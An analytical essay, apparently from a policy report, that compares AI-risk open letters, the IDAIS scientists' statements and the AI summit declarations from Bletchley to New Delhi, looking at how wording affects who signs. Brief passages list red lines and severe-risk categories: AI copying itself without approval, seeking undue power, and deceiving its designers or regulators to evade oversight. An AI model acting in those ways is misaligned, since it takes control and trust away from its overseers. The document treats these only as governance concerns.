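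The signers' remarks show how well this worked. Dean Ball, who leads strategic futures at OpenAI, didn't know whether or when a slowdown might be necessary but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI employee opposed stopping altogether and called this the first such letter that seemed "meaningfully reasonable". Their colleague Leo Gao wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. A call for immediate action would probably have lost the first two signers, and a statement that ruled out a stop might have lost Carroll.

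OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic supported it with little qualification, while OpenAI wrote that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". In 2023, FLI had quoted a similar phrase from OpenAI and replied that the point had come. This letter didn't specify a date, so OpenAI could endorse it without having to agree to one.

The letter had 1,224 signers by the day after its release. Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, compared a slightly earlier count with the number of employees shown on LinkedIn:

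| Company | Signers on 28 July 2026 | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces these figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. LinkedIn profiles are a rough guide to staff numbers and include people far from research. The Google figure may be too high, because the signers come from all of Google while the employee count appears to cover only DeepMind. A 4% share doesn't show how many people refused, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior staff. Mowshowitz notes that far more than 4% of the best-known people signed. He found SpaceX's xAI conspicuously absent.

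The differences between companies are probably more informative than the total. An Anthropic employee was about three times as likely to sign as an OpenAI employee. That could reflect stronger fears among Anthropic's staff, but the company's chief executive and several co-founders had signed, which makes signing safer for their employees.

### Whether the letter could have said more

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the letter was on the "Pareto frontier" between content and signatures, meaning that any stronger wording would have lost signers. He credited the drafters with asking for preparation instead of intervention, writing "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown", and not spelling out the full danger. He would have preferred a more explicit letter, but he supported leaving out the word "stop" because he believed it would have lost many signatures.

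Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, went through the letter sentence by sentence and judged it "decent by the standards of 2024" but too soft. The letter opens with the hope that AI could create a much better future, then a warning that this is not guaranteed. According to Soares, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. He wrote that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once, and the engineers would look bad if they began a joint statement by praising the bridge's potential to improve commutes.

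His sharpest criticism is of the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects readers will think of current problems, such as AI models that break into other companies' systems, while some signers mean that future AI could replace humanity. *Deliberate ambiguity* is wording that lets people who disagree each read it in their own way. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thought this was the right choice.

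Soares also objected to the terms "security measures" and "oversight" because they sound like familiar solutions and may lead readers to conclude that ordinary precautions will be enough. He considers such precautions futile once AI is rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz replied that these measures are necessary even if they aren't sufficient. He would first get people to take them and later show that more is needed.

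Soares proposed replacement wording, which said that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". This still requests only an option, and "may" still lets a cautious signer avoid claiming that the option will be needed. Mowshowitz agreed that people should be able to say this much but expected that many would not. Neither of them could test this, because a test would require two versions of the letter and two similar groups of employees.

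The evidence about the signers gives some support to each side. The word "stop" might have driven away the OpenAI employee who opposed stopping. But Dario Amodei and Dawn Song had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, so mentioning extinction in 2026 would presumably not have put them off. It might have put off some of the thousand or so less famous signers, who had more to fear from their employers or colleagues.

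Segerie writes that the organisers of the red lines call hesitated for a long time over the word "extinction" and left it out because it would have kept most heads of state and organisations from signing. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead. Early trials with potential signers and advice from others suggested that policymakers would find this more concrete. The phrase is milder, but it arguably describes the danger better, since loss of control would precede extinction in most of the scenarios that worry these researchers.

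Soares's objection is strongest if the letter was mainly meant to inform the public, because readers cannot tell which of two meanings a signer had in mind. It is weaker if the letter was meant to get the US government to start preparing, since officials can do that without settling how bad the worst case is. Soares called the letter's warning about AI accelerating beyond human control "solid", and anyone who reads that sentence will know the signers fear more than hacking.

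### Researchers who agreed but would not sign

Around the time FLI was gathering names for its superintelligence statement, a smaller group privately circulated a sentence supporting a ban on superintelligence. They sent it to people who had done AI safety research, mostly outside the leading companies. Some recipients agreed with the sentence but declined to sign it. The organisers collected their reasons and replied to each.

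| Reason for refusing | Organisers' reply |
|---|---|
| I already say this in public | A signature adds weight for very little extra effort |
| One of the terms is ambiguous | Any short sentence for a large group has this problem, and a change means asking every signer again |
| It leaves out my main concern | Adding it would put off people with other concerns |
| I would not support a permanent ban | The sentence doesn't mention permanence, and governments can reverse any ban |
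| It doesn't explain how the ban would end | Scientific agreement and public support would end it, as with other bans |
| Policy is outside my field | Policymakers need clear signals from experts before they take hard decisions |
| I am not really an expert | The list can show each person's role and let readers judge |
| We should save our political influence for a crisis | The public will respond badly to a crisis if experts have stayed silent until then |
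| I don't want to expose myself | Sign on condition that enough others do |

The organisers also considered it a good reason not to sign if someone agreed with the core of the sentence but thought it misrepresented their view. They still asked such people to weigh the inaccuracy against the alternative. A researcher acting alone might have to write a bestseller and appear on many podcasts to make an equally visible contribution.

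FLI's two conditions directly address the objections about the ban's permanence and how it would end. The smaller group had left such details out of its sentence so that the public could remember it, and told researchers to put their caveats in a longer document. FLI fitted its conditions into 30 words, so the smaller group may have lost these signers without making its sentence much easier to remember.

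Other people refused for reasons unrelated to content, such as fear of publicity, doubts about their own expertise or a wish to wait for a better moment. No rewording would address these. Even a statement with one clause therefore loses some people who believe it, which the earlier argument about clauses misses because it assumes that anyone who accepts every clause will sign.

The people who reported these reasons wanted signatures, and they did not report how many researchers gave each reason. Some researchers may also have called a term ambiguous out of politeness, because that is easier than telling a colleague that the whole project seems unwise.

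### Asking first, signing conditionally and adding comments

One reader of the exchange thought the organisers had worked in the wrong order by writing a sentence and then asking researchers to accept it. The reader suggested first asking the people whose names matter most what they would be willing to sign, then revising the draft until none of them had a major objection. Scientific societies often write their position statements this way. CAIS did something similar in 2023, when it showed its sentence to a few well-known experts first, and FLI reportedly secured some major names before circulating its superintelligence statement more widely.

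The people consulted first become pivotal parties in Underdal's sense, so a text that suits the most cautious of them may be weaker than most later signers would have accepted. Organisers can reduce this risk by choosing the first group for its range of opinion as well as its fame.

A *conditional signature* takes effect only once enough other people, or particular people, have signed. The smaller group offered this option to researchers who didn't want to stand out. They compared the situation to a *stag hunt*, a standard game theory example. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, but each can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who doubts that the others will take part will settle for a hare.

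Suppose ten researchers all agree with a statement. One would sign alone, two would sign if at least two others did, and the remaining seven would need three others, four others, and so on up to nine. On an open list, the first researcher signs and everyone else waits, because the others all need at least two names. An outsider who sees only one signature might conclude that nobody else agrees.

Now suppose the ten privately tell an organiser how many others must sign before they will. The organiser looks for the largest number *k* for which at least *k* people each need no more than *k* − 1 others. Here *k* is ten, because nobody needs more than nine others. The organiser can publish all ten names at once, with the same text and the same people.

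Such a list can be fragile. If the researcher who was willing to sign alone withdrew, the person who needed nine other signers would have only eight and would drop out too. That would leave too few for the person who needed eight, and so on until the list was empty. If the person who needed nine withdrew instead, the other nine could still sign. Organisers therefore benefit from finding a few people who will sign regardless of how many others do.

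Conditional signatures also require people to trust the organiser to keep their commitments secret. FLI's pause letter leaked before its planned release, and a similar leak of conditional signatures would expose the people who had wanted to avoid attention. If the organiser changes the text, everyone has to confirm again. The method also doesn't win over people who disagree with the statement itself.

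Comments printed beside the text are better suited to disagreement. The *Pacing the Frontier* website carries 76 such comments, from about one in fifteen of the 1,171 people listed there at the time. In one, Gao warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI gets so good at building better AI that progress runs away like a nuclear chain reaction. This comment is much closer to the candour Soares wanted than anything in the shared text. In 2023, Bruce Schneier might have used a comment to explain that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction, instead of clarifying this in a blog post afterwards.

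A signer's comment does little to correct the shared text if few people read it. Journalists will usually quote the shared text, and the website initially shows only a handful of the 76 comments. An official who does read them will find that some signers want a slowdown while others want only the option of one, which makes the letter a less useful guide to what the industry would accept.

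## Detailed statements from a small group of scientists

The organisers of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) choose a small group of people who are likely to agree, and that group writes down as much as its members can all accept. The campaigners of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, reworded their demands to suit the people they hoped would sign. The first four IDAIS statements have only 19 to 32 signers each, but the Beijing statement ties with the pause letter for the highest specificity score in the earlier comparison.

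### How a dialogue works

Fynn Heide, who now runs the Safe AI Forum, co-wrote a guide to such meetings, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide 2023), in the month of the first one. The three advise organisers to invite people who will engage constructively, most of them with a technical background, and to include both Americans and Chinese but no official government representatives. They also write that guests from third countries make the meeting feel less like a contest between two rivals.

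The guide recommends joint inquiry over negotiation. If the group is deadlocked, facilitators can split it into smaller groups to look for a position everyone can share. Participants may later repeat what they heard, but not reveal who said it. Much of this advice comes from the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear arms.

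The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 settled their text on the first day. The next day they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.ai (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In Venice that September, participants spent the first half of the meeting on the statement and then showed it to policy experts (*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). Because the officials and executives were responding to finished texts, they were not pivotal in Underdal's terms, and the scientists didn't have to weaken a red line to keep a minister's support.

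### Five statements

| Meeting | Signers | New to the series | Most specific demands | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 19 | Registration of powerful models; immediate shutdown of any system that crosses a red line; a third of AI research budgets for safety | What the red lines are |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Five red lines; market access only for countries that pass an international audit; a third of budgets again | How much of each behaviour is too much |
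| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | 15 | An international emergency body; proof of safety before release; independent audits | Which capabilities trigger the duties |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 11 | Mandatory safety evaluations; red lines that outsiders can verify | Who would do the verifying |
| London, April 2026 | All four founders and other experts | | A legal compact on testing and delayed release; mandatory screening of DNA orders | Which capabilities trigger a delay |

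The Oxford group, which met at nearby Ditchley Park, wanted governments to be able to terminate a dangerous AI system and every copy of it. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced models would not cross a red line. But the text, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI reproduces, does not define the red lines.

Five months later, the Beijing group named five. According to IDAIS, no AI system should:

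- be able to make copies of itself, or make itself more capable, unless humans expressly approve and help
- take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence"
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

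Three of these lines prohibit an ability and not just its use. A model that could copy itself but never did so would still break the first. A ban on an ability is easier to apply before release, because a developer can test what a model is able to do, while its behaviour may only become clear later. The line on power covers only what a system does, and "unduly" is open to interpretation, as are "substantially" and "serious". The lines are more specific than anything in the later Global Call for AI Red Lines, but a regulator could not enforce them as written.

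The Beijing group also proposed an international audit to deal with countries that had signed nothing. The audit would check each country's AI rules against a global standard, and countries that failed would lose access to global markets. The signers didn't say who would run the audit or how large economies could be made to accept it.

In Venice, the participants turned to enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes an international body through which national AI safety authorities would agree on minimum precautions, including registering models, reporting incidents and setting *tripwires* (warning signs that trigger a planned response).

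The second proposal is a safety assurance framework. Regulators set early-warning thresholds somewhat below the red lines, and developers test their models against them. If a model stays under the thresholds, limited testing is enough. If it exceeds them, the developer must submit a *safety case*, here a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trains the model further or releases it. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if someone ran it in conditions the safety case did not cover.

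The funding target in the Venice statement is uncertain. The first two statements included a call for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. In Venice, the signers called for new global research funds, which should grow to "a significant fraction" of world spending on AI research, according to the copy in the policy archive AGORA. But Gardels, who edits the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, a co-host of the meeting, prints the recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* with a target of "a third". He may have had an earlier draft, in which case the group softened its most specific demand before publishing, but neither version shows which came first.

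Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter from a Beijing consultancy whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, says that much of the statement repeats earlier ones. The main change is the claim that some current systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. Earlier statements had placed the risks largely in the future.

The London group met at the Royal Society and wrote about two kinds of misuse. The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Preventing AI-Driven Attacks from Causing Widespread Harm to Society* (2026, in Chinese). On cyberattacks, the signers wanted governments and developers to set capability thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, under a legal compact rather than voluntary promises alone. Vetted defenders would get early access to repair weaknesses first. On biology, the signers called for mandatory screening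 of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also wanted dangerous knowledge filtered out of the training data of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and which can't be recalled once released.

The signers' warning about non-state groups gaining state-level cyberattack abilities covers the year to April 2027. They also wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out attacks that used to take specialists weeks. That sounds close to the fourth Beijing red line, but the London statement doesn't mention red lines.

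### Whether the texts and signers changed

Specificity did not rise steadily. By the scoring method used earlier, the Oxford and London statements would each score about 8 points, compared with 10 for Beijing, partly because neither has anything as forceful as the condition on market access. The London measures are the most practical of the series. A company that makes synthetic DNA could start screening orders immediately, which is not true of enforcing the line on "unduly" increasing power. But the London signers call their measures "illustrative steps", and their central request is only that states recognise a common threat and commit to preventing it. None of the Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements gives a numerical capability threshold.

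According to the lists on the International Dialogues on AI Safety website, about half of the signers in Beijing and Venice were new, as were about a third in Shanghai. At least six people signed all of the first four statements, including Bengio, Yao, Russell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield.

The Oxford signers were mostly academics. The Beijing meeting added executives from Chinese AI companies, including ByteDance's head of research, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. New signers in Venice included an Anthropic researcher, a senior official of Singapore's media and technology regulator, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Four of the 31 Venice signers worked for the Safe AI Forum, so a small part of the growth came from the organisers' own staff.

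### Why the signers could agree on so much

Selection largely explains how a small group can agree on a detailed statement. In the invented example of 1,000 experts and six clauses, 262 experts accept all six. An organiser who knew who they were could invite 24 of them and publish the full statement unanimously. Of 24 experts picked at random, only about six would sign.

A small group can also revise its text more easily. The organisers of an open letter would have to ask every signer again after changing a word, but in a room of 24, someone who dislikes a clause can suggest another wording on the spot. Some of the loose adverbs in the red lines may have come from such suggestions, though they could also reflect doubt about where the limits belong.

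People can also sign more freely when they speak only for themselves. Guest and colleagues warn that some participants have little influence over their own organisations, and that unless the others understand this, trust will suffer when an organisation acts against its representative's stated views. For example, Zhipu AI's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, which puts the onus on developers to show that their systems will not cross the red lines. The company then promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework, but had not done so by the time of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

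A second case is closer to a direct comparison. Two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank, signed the Shanghai statement as individuals. That statement calls for verifiable red lines. The World AI Conference opened in the same city the day after the dialogue ended, and CAICT helped present updated safety commitments for Chinese companies there. These commitments are less detailed than the statement. According to Concordia AI, they cover risks in "frontier fields" without defining those risks, and they drop an earlier mention of AI agents and robots. Five more companies had joined, bringing the total to 22.

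Finally, most of these signers, like most people who sign open letters, would not be the ones to carry out what they endorsed. The exceptions were the few company executives on the Beijing list, but their signatures did not commit their employers.

### What agreement among chosen people shows

If organisers invite people who already worry about extreme risks, their signatures on a statement about those risks are unsurprising. The word "consensus" in the titles can suggest that scientists in general agree, but a few dozen invited guests cannot establish that. The published lists also omit anyone who declined an invitation or attended without signing. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is on none of the first four lists.

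About 400 people from 34 countries signed the scientists' letter on AI and cybersecurity of October 2026, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They wanted an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, close to what 31 people had proposed in Venice. So at least part of the IDAIS programme appeals to many more scientists, and hundreds of experts will sign a fairly detailed text. However, the letter is only a partial check on wider opinion, because it dealt with a single subject after a series of alarming incidents and its signers selected themselves. LeCun again did not sign, arguing that the incidents were mainly engineering failures.

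Defenders of the dialogues can reply that the dialogues were never meant to poll opinion. Guest and colleagues worry that developers in the United States and China will each skip safety measures because they expect the other side to. A published statement can create common knowledge that experts in both countries share this concern. Yao and Bengio serve that purpose better than a representative sample of computer scientists would, because of who they are and whom they can reach.

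I find this reply a convincing defence of choosing the signers, and it also gives a reason to keep the detail. Americans and Chinese who agree that AI should be "safe" may mean different things by it, but they are less likely to misunderstand each other about a system that copies itself without permission. Still, trust between scientists doesn't automatically extend to their governments. Gardels credits the Pugwash meetings with helping to bring about several arms control treaties, and they won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. But Guest and colleagues write that the meetings lost credibility in the United States because many considered a funder biased towards communism, and that President Johnson's administration avoided contact for fear of political attacks.

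### Whether any demand reappeared

Most direct claims of influence come from people involved in the dialogues. In the press release on the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the founders, said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as references for policies and regulations, but he didn't name a policy. The organisers also reported that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in Beijing, though this may have been politeness.

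The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, wrote that the Oxford and Beijing statements had informed official negotiations. It cites *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), which isn't an independent source, since its lead author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice and Shanghai statements. The paper describes the Oxford and Beijing statements in a survey of diplomatic contacts that also covers official talks in Geneva and Henry Kissinger's 2023 discussions with Xi Jinping. The passage doesn't trace any clause from the statements into an official negotiation.

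Citations are easier to verify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the Beijing statement among its references, though Bengio chairs that report. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) credits the dialogues with fostering scientific consensus on extreme risks. Both show that people writing about policy know of the series, but not that its recommendations have been adopted.

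The best evidence of influence is the link between IDAIS signatories and the China AI Safety and Development Association, which China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe the association as a victory for a group of experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. Three of the most prominent, Yao, Fu Ying and the government adviser Xue Lan, had signed IDAIS statements. But Singer and colleagues give the Bletchley summit and the extinction statement as examples of what made the subject respectable in China. They also found that the association mainly represented the country abroad and had not yet brought about substantive safety policy at home.

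Several Chinese texts resemble the statements without any visible link:

| IDAIS demand | Similar text | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Red lines (Oxford and Beijing) | Premier Li Qiang calls human control of AI a red line | He said it in January 2024, before the Beijing meeting |
| Shutdown procedures (Oxford) | A Chinese statement that humanity must be able to "press the stop button" | The idea is common and the wording differs |
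| Early-warning thresholds (Venice) | Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of 2025, with warning indicators and red lines | The laboratory's director had proposed both kinds of line in July 2024, before Venice |
| Mutual recognition of safety rules (Venice) | A 2025 action plan from the World AI Conference, with mutually recognised safety testing | The plan names no body to carry it out |

Li's remark comes from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, and the phrase about the stop button comes from MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The laboratory's framework is the closest match. It covers self-replication, deception, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks, all of which appear in some form among the Beijing red lines. Its developers tested 18 models against it. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, and they may have brought ideas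 from the dialogues back to the laboratory or taken the laboratory's ideas to Venice. Both texts could also have drawn on company frameworks elsewhere, which used similar thresholds.

The scientists' most exact demand, that a set share of AI research and development spending go to safety, has had the least visible influence. The Chinese action plan asks for more investment in safety research, but Concordia AI's summary of it mentions no share of the budget. At a forum that Concordia AI held at the World AI Conference, one speaker proposed 10% of AI research and development, less than a third of what the scientists had asked for. The scientists' five red lines also did not include the clearest one on which the United States and China have agreed, that humans and not AI should control nuclear weapons.

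*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that those jurisdictions' rules match poorly with the debate on red lines. Such red lines would require developers to show before release that a model lacks a given dangerous capability. The Beijing group had asked for much the same proof. In September 2026, five months after the London group called for a legal compact, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with the White House. According to Reuters, its safety measures are voluntary and it has no formal means of enforcement.

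## What governments would sign, from Bletchley to New Delhi

In April 2026, scientists in London called for a legal compact on AI misuse, which four government summits had failed to produce. The declarations from Bletchley Park (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026) create no legal duties, and the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention severe risks. Many of the same countries had to decide whether to sign each text, so the declarations are a better test than the open letters of whether vague wording attracts signers.

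### How a summit text takes shape

Diplomats and experts usually work on a summit's final document for weeks before the leaders arrive, according to the news site Worldcrunch. They bracket the passages they disagree on and leave the last few for the leaders to settle. A government that dislikes the result can decline to sign, so the host needs the consent of every country it wants as a signatory.

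Suppose a draft reads "Governments will [test] [encourage companies to test] frontier AI before its release." One country objects to the first option because it has no agency that could run the tests, while another thinks the second is worthless. The host can choose the weaker wording, delete the sentence, or keep the stronger wording and lose a signature. If the objection comes from a country the host can do without, the host may keep the sentence. But the United States and China are pivotal, in Underdal's terms, and either can get a clause removed just by threatening not to sign.

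EU records show how little time there can be for bargaining. The member governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, must approve any text that the European Commission endorses for the Union. According to the Council of the EU's *Information to the Council and request for endorsement* (2024), they discussed drafts of the Seoul texts on 8 May 2024 and had revised versions by 13 May, eight days before the summit. The Council's officials recommended allowing later changes only if the substance of the EU's positions stayed the same. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2023) records that members finished voting on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. After that, changing an important clause would have meant reopening an agreement among 27 governments.

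Hosts can also keep a contested clause by moving it to another document. The summit's chair can publish a statement in its own name, a smaller group of countries can sign a separate, firmer text, or the declaration can "take note of" a document, which acknowledges that it exists without endorsing it. Hosts used all three methods at the AI summits.

### What the Bletchley signers conceded

At Bletchley, less than eight months after the release of GPT-4, 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". In the UK government's text, they attributed this danger to misuse and to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that AI might not do what people want. They also acknowledged that nobody fully understands what these models can do, so their abilities are hard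 to predict. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

The governments left nearly all of the response to individual countries. They agreed that countries "should consider" a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and that each could classify risks under its own laws. Each government would also write its own "respective" policies. They gave developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and mentioned testing as one way to meet it. But they only encouraged "context-appropriate" transparency about developers' plans to measure and limit harmful capabilities.

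The Bletchley Declaration doesn't use the words "extinction" or "existential", although the heads of three leading AI companies had warned of extinction five months earlier. It doesn't name a regulator, require any test before release, or describe an ability that would oblige a developer to stop. It also leaves out military AI. According to a note in the later Paris statement, the summits dealt only with civil uses.

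The phrase "human intent" may be an example of deliberate ambiguity. It doesn't specify whose intent counts, so a government that wants AI to serve each user's purposes and one that wants AI to obey the state can both accept it. "Trustworthy" and "human-centric" leave similar room for different readings. Vague phrases such as "as appropriate" aren't deliberate ambiguity, because everyone can see that they let each government decide.

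Diplomats have long relied on ambiguous wording. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States acknowledged that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait believed there was only one China, without stating whether it agreed. This let the two governments build a relationship while still disagreeing about Taiwan. Readers can rarely prove from a text alone that its drafters wanted a phrase to have two meanings, and the drafters have little reason to admit it. "Human intent", for example, may simply have been the term AI researchers used.

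### China at Bletchley

Some British politicians opposed inviting China to the summit. Rishi Sunak acknowledged this objection in a speech a week beforehand, and replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power. Little is public about what Chinese diplomats asked for in return, so the best evidence is how the British organised the meeting.

China endorsed the declaration on the first day. On the second, ten countries and the EU met leading AI companies to discuss testing new models, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). This chair's statement lists everyone involved, and China is not on the list. The British therefore got China's signature on a general account of the risks and discussed the practical work with a smaller group of mostly Western and allied countries.

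Chinese academics at the summit had already signed a stricter text, the IDAIS statement from Oxford. The declaration their government endorsed contains none of that statement's main demands, such as registration of powerful models. Signatures from a country's leading scientists are therefore a poor guide to what its government will sign. The other governments didn't adopt the demands either, so their absence doesn't show that China weakened the declaration.

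### Severe risk at Seoul

The Seoul summit produced one text for leaders and another for ministers. The leaders' declaration has the same signers as the testing statement from Bletchley's second day, according to the Australian government's copy. In the UK government's version, the leaders call for cooperation to "protect and promote democratic values", which China would presumably have refused to endorse. But the group had already met without China six months earlier, so the phrase is more likely a result of China's absence than its cause.

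The ministers of 27 countries, together with the EU, went much further on severe risks than the governments at Bletchley had. In their statement from the AI Seoul Summit, they identified two kinds of dangerous model:

- one that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons
- one that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by copying and adapting itself "without explicit human approval or permission".

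The second is close to the first IDAIS red line from Beijing, but the ministers only recognised that such systems could pose a severe risk and did not call for a ban.

The ministers also planned to work out the thresholds at which risks become severe, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* presented this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds. Because it was only an ambition, ministers could miss the deadline without breaking a promise, and meeting it would produce only proposals. Still, anyone could check in February 2025 whether the proposals existed.

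China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). China may have objected to the new detail about severe risks. It may also have objected that the text built on a leaders' meeting it had not joined and gave a "unique role" to AI safety institutes, since China did not yet have a counterpart to the British and American ones. Brazil and Ireland, which had both endorsed Bletchley, are also missing from the signatories, though Ireland's absence matters less because the EU signed.

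### A vague text that the United States and Britain refused

Governments did not mention the threshold proposals in the Paris statement. France had widened the agenda to five topics: the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (reproduced by Digital Watch, 2025) lists wider access to AI, good jobs and environmental sustainability among its priorities. The word "risks" appears once, in a promise to address "the risks of AI to information integrity". The signers commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not repeat the warnings made there.

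Days before the summit, the newsletter Transformer published a draft dated 30 January 2025. In Transformer's *Leaked*, Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, said the draft contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", so the omissions were deliberate. Nick Moës of The Future Society was more positive about parts of the draft, including a planned observatory to study AI's energy use.

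Fifty-seven countries, including China, signed the Paris statement, as did the UN, several international organisations and one AI company, Hugging Face. Six countries from the Bletchley list did not sign: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some may not have been asked, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher who attended, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that several Bletchley participants besides the US and the UK refused.

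The US government did not give its reasons for not signing, according to the Law Gazette, but reports from the time agree fairly well about what it disliked. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the Americans had insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions the UN several times and has "sustainable" in its title. It doesn't mention existential risk, but given Bouverot's views, the French would probably have left that out without American pressure.

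JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry", the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports. Worldcrunch concluded that the US objected more to the worldview behind the statement than to its language. None of these reports suggests that the US found the text too specific.

The timing also made a compromise difficult. The EU's members discussed a first draft on 14 January 2025, six days before Donald Trump took office, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They approved the text on 6 February, four days before the summit. Removing "inclusive" and "sustainable" after that would have meant changing the title and consulting all the members again. France kept both words, and the United States did not sign.

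One sentence about governance seems to have caused trouble. In the EU's copy of 7 February (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, 2025), the participants are working towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". In both the leaked draft and the final text, they only take note of discussions in international forums. A working group with members from 29 states had spent seven months on such a mapping, and its two co-chairs then described the work in their own names (Singh and Verdier, *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*). A government may have objected to the sentence, or the change may have come from careless editing.

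### Britain's complaint about too little detail

Britain said it refused to sign the Paris statement because the text "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with harder questions of national security. Taken literally, this was a complaint that the text was too vague. The minister Baroness Twycross repeated this explanation five months later in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit (Twycross, 2025).

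Several observers doubted this explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to find anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green attribute the decision partly to Britain's wish to align with the United States and partly to its preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. The prime minister's office denied following the Trump administration.

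Italy made a similar complaint about one initiative, the Public Interest AI Platform, which nine countries were launching to support shared AI projects. Like every other EU member, Italy voted to endorse the statement, but in an attached note it said it would decide later whether to join the platform because there were "not enough details about it available to date", according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). A lack of detail may make even friendly governments hesitate to join an initiative.

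Some campaigners also thought a vague text was worse than none. CSIS reports that the Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it was so vague and unambitious. The vagueness was supposed to keep governments willing to sign, but it lost the summit the support of people who had welcomed the Bletchley summit.

### Almost everyone signs in New Delhi

The New Delhi declaration has the longest list of signatories of any summit text. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Indian embassy in Belgrade, names 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development. The list includes both Russia and Ukraine, and both Israel and Iran. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

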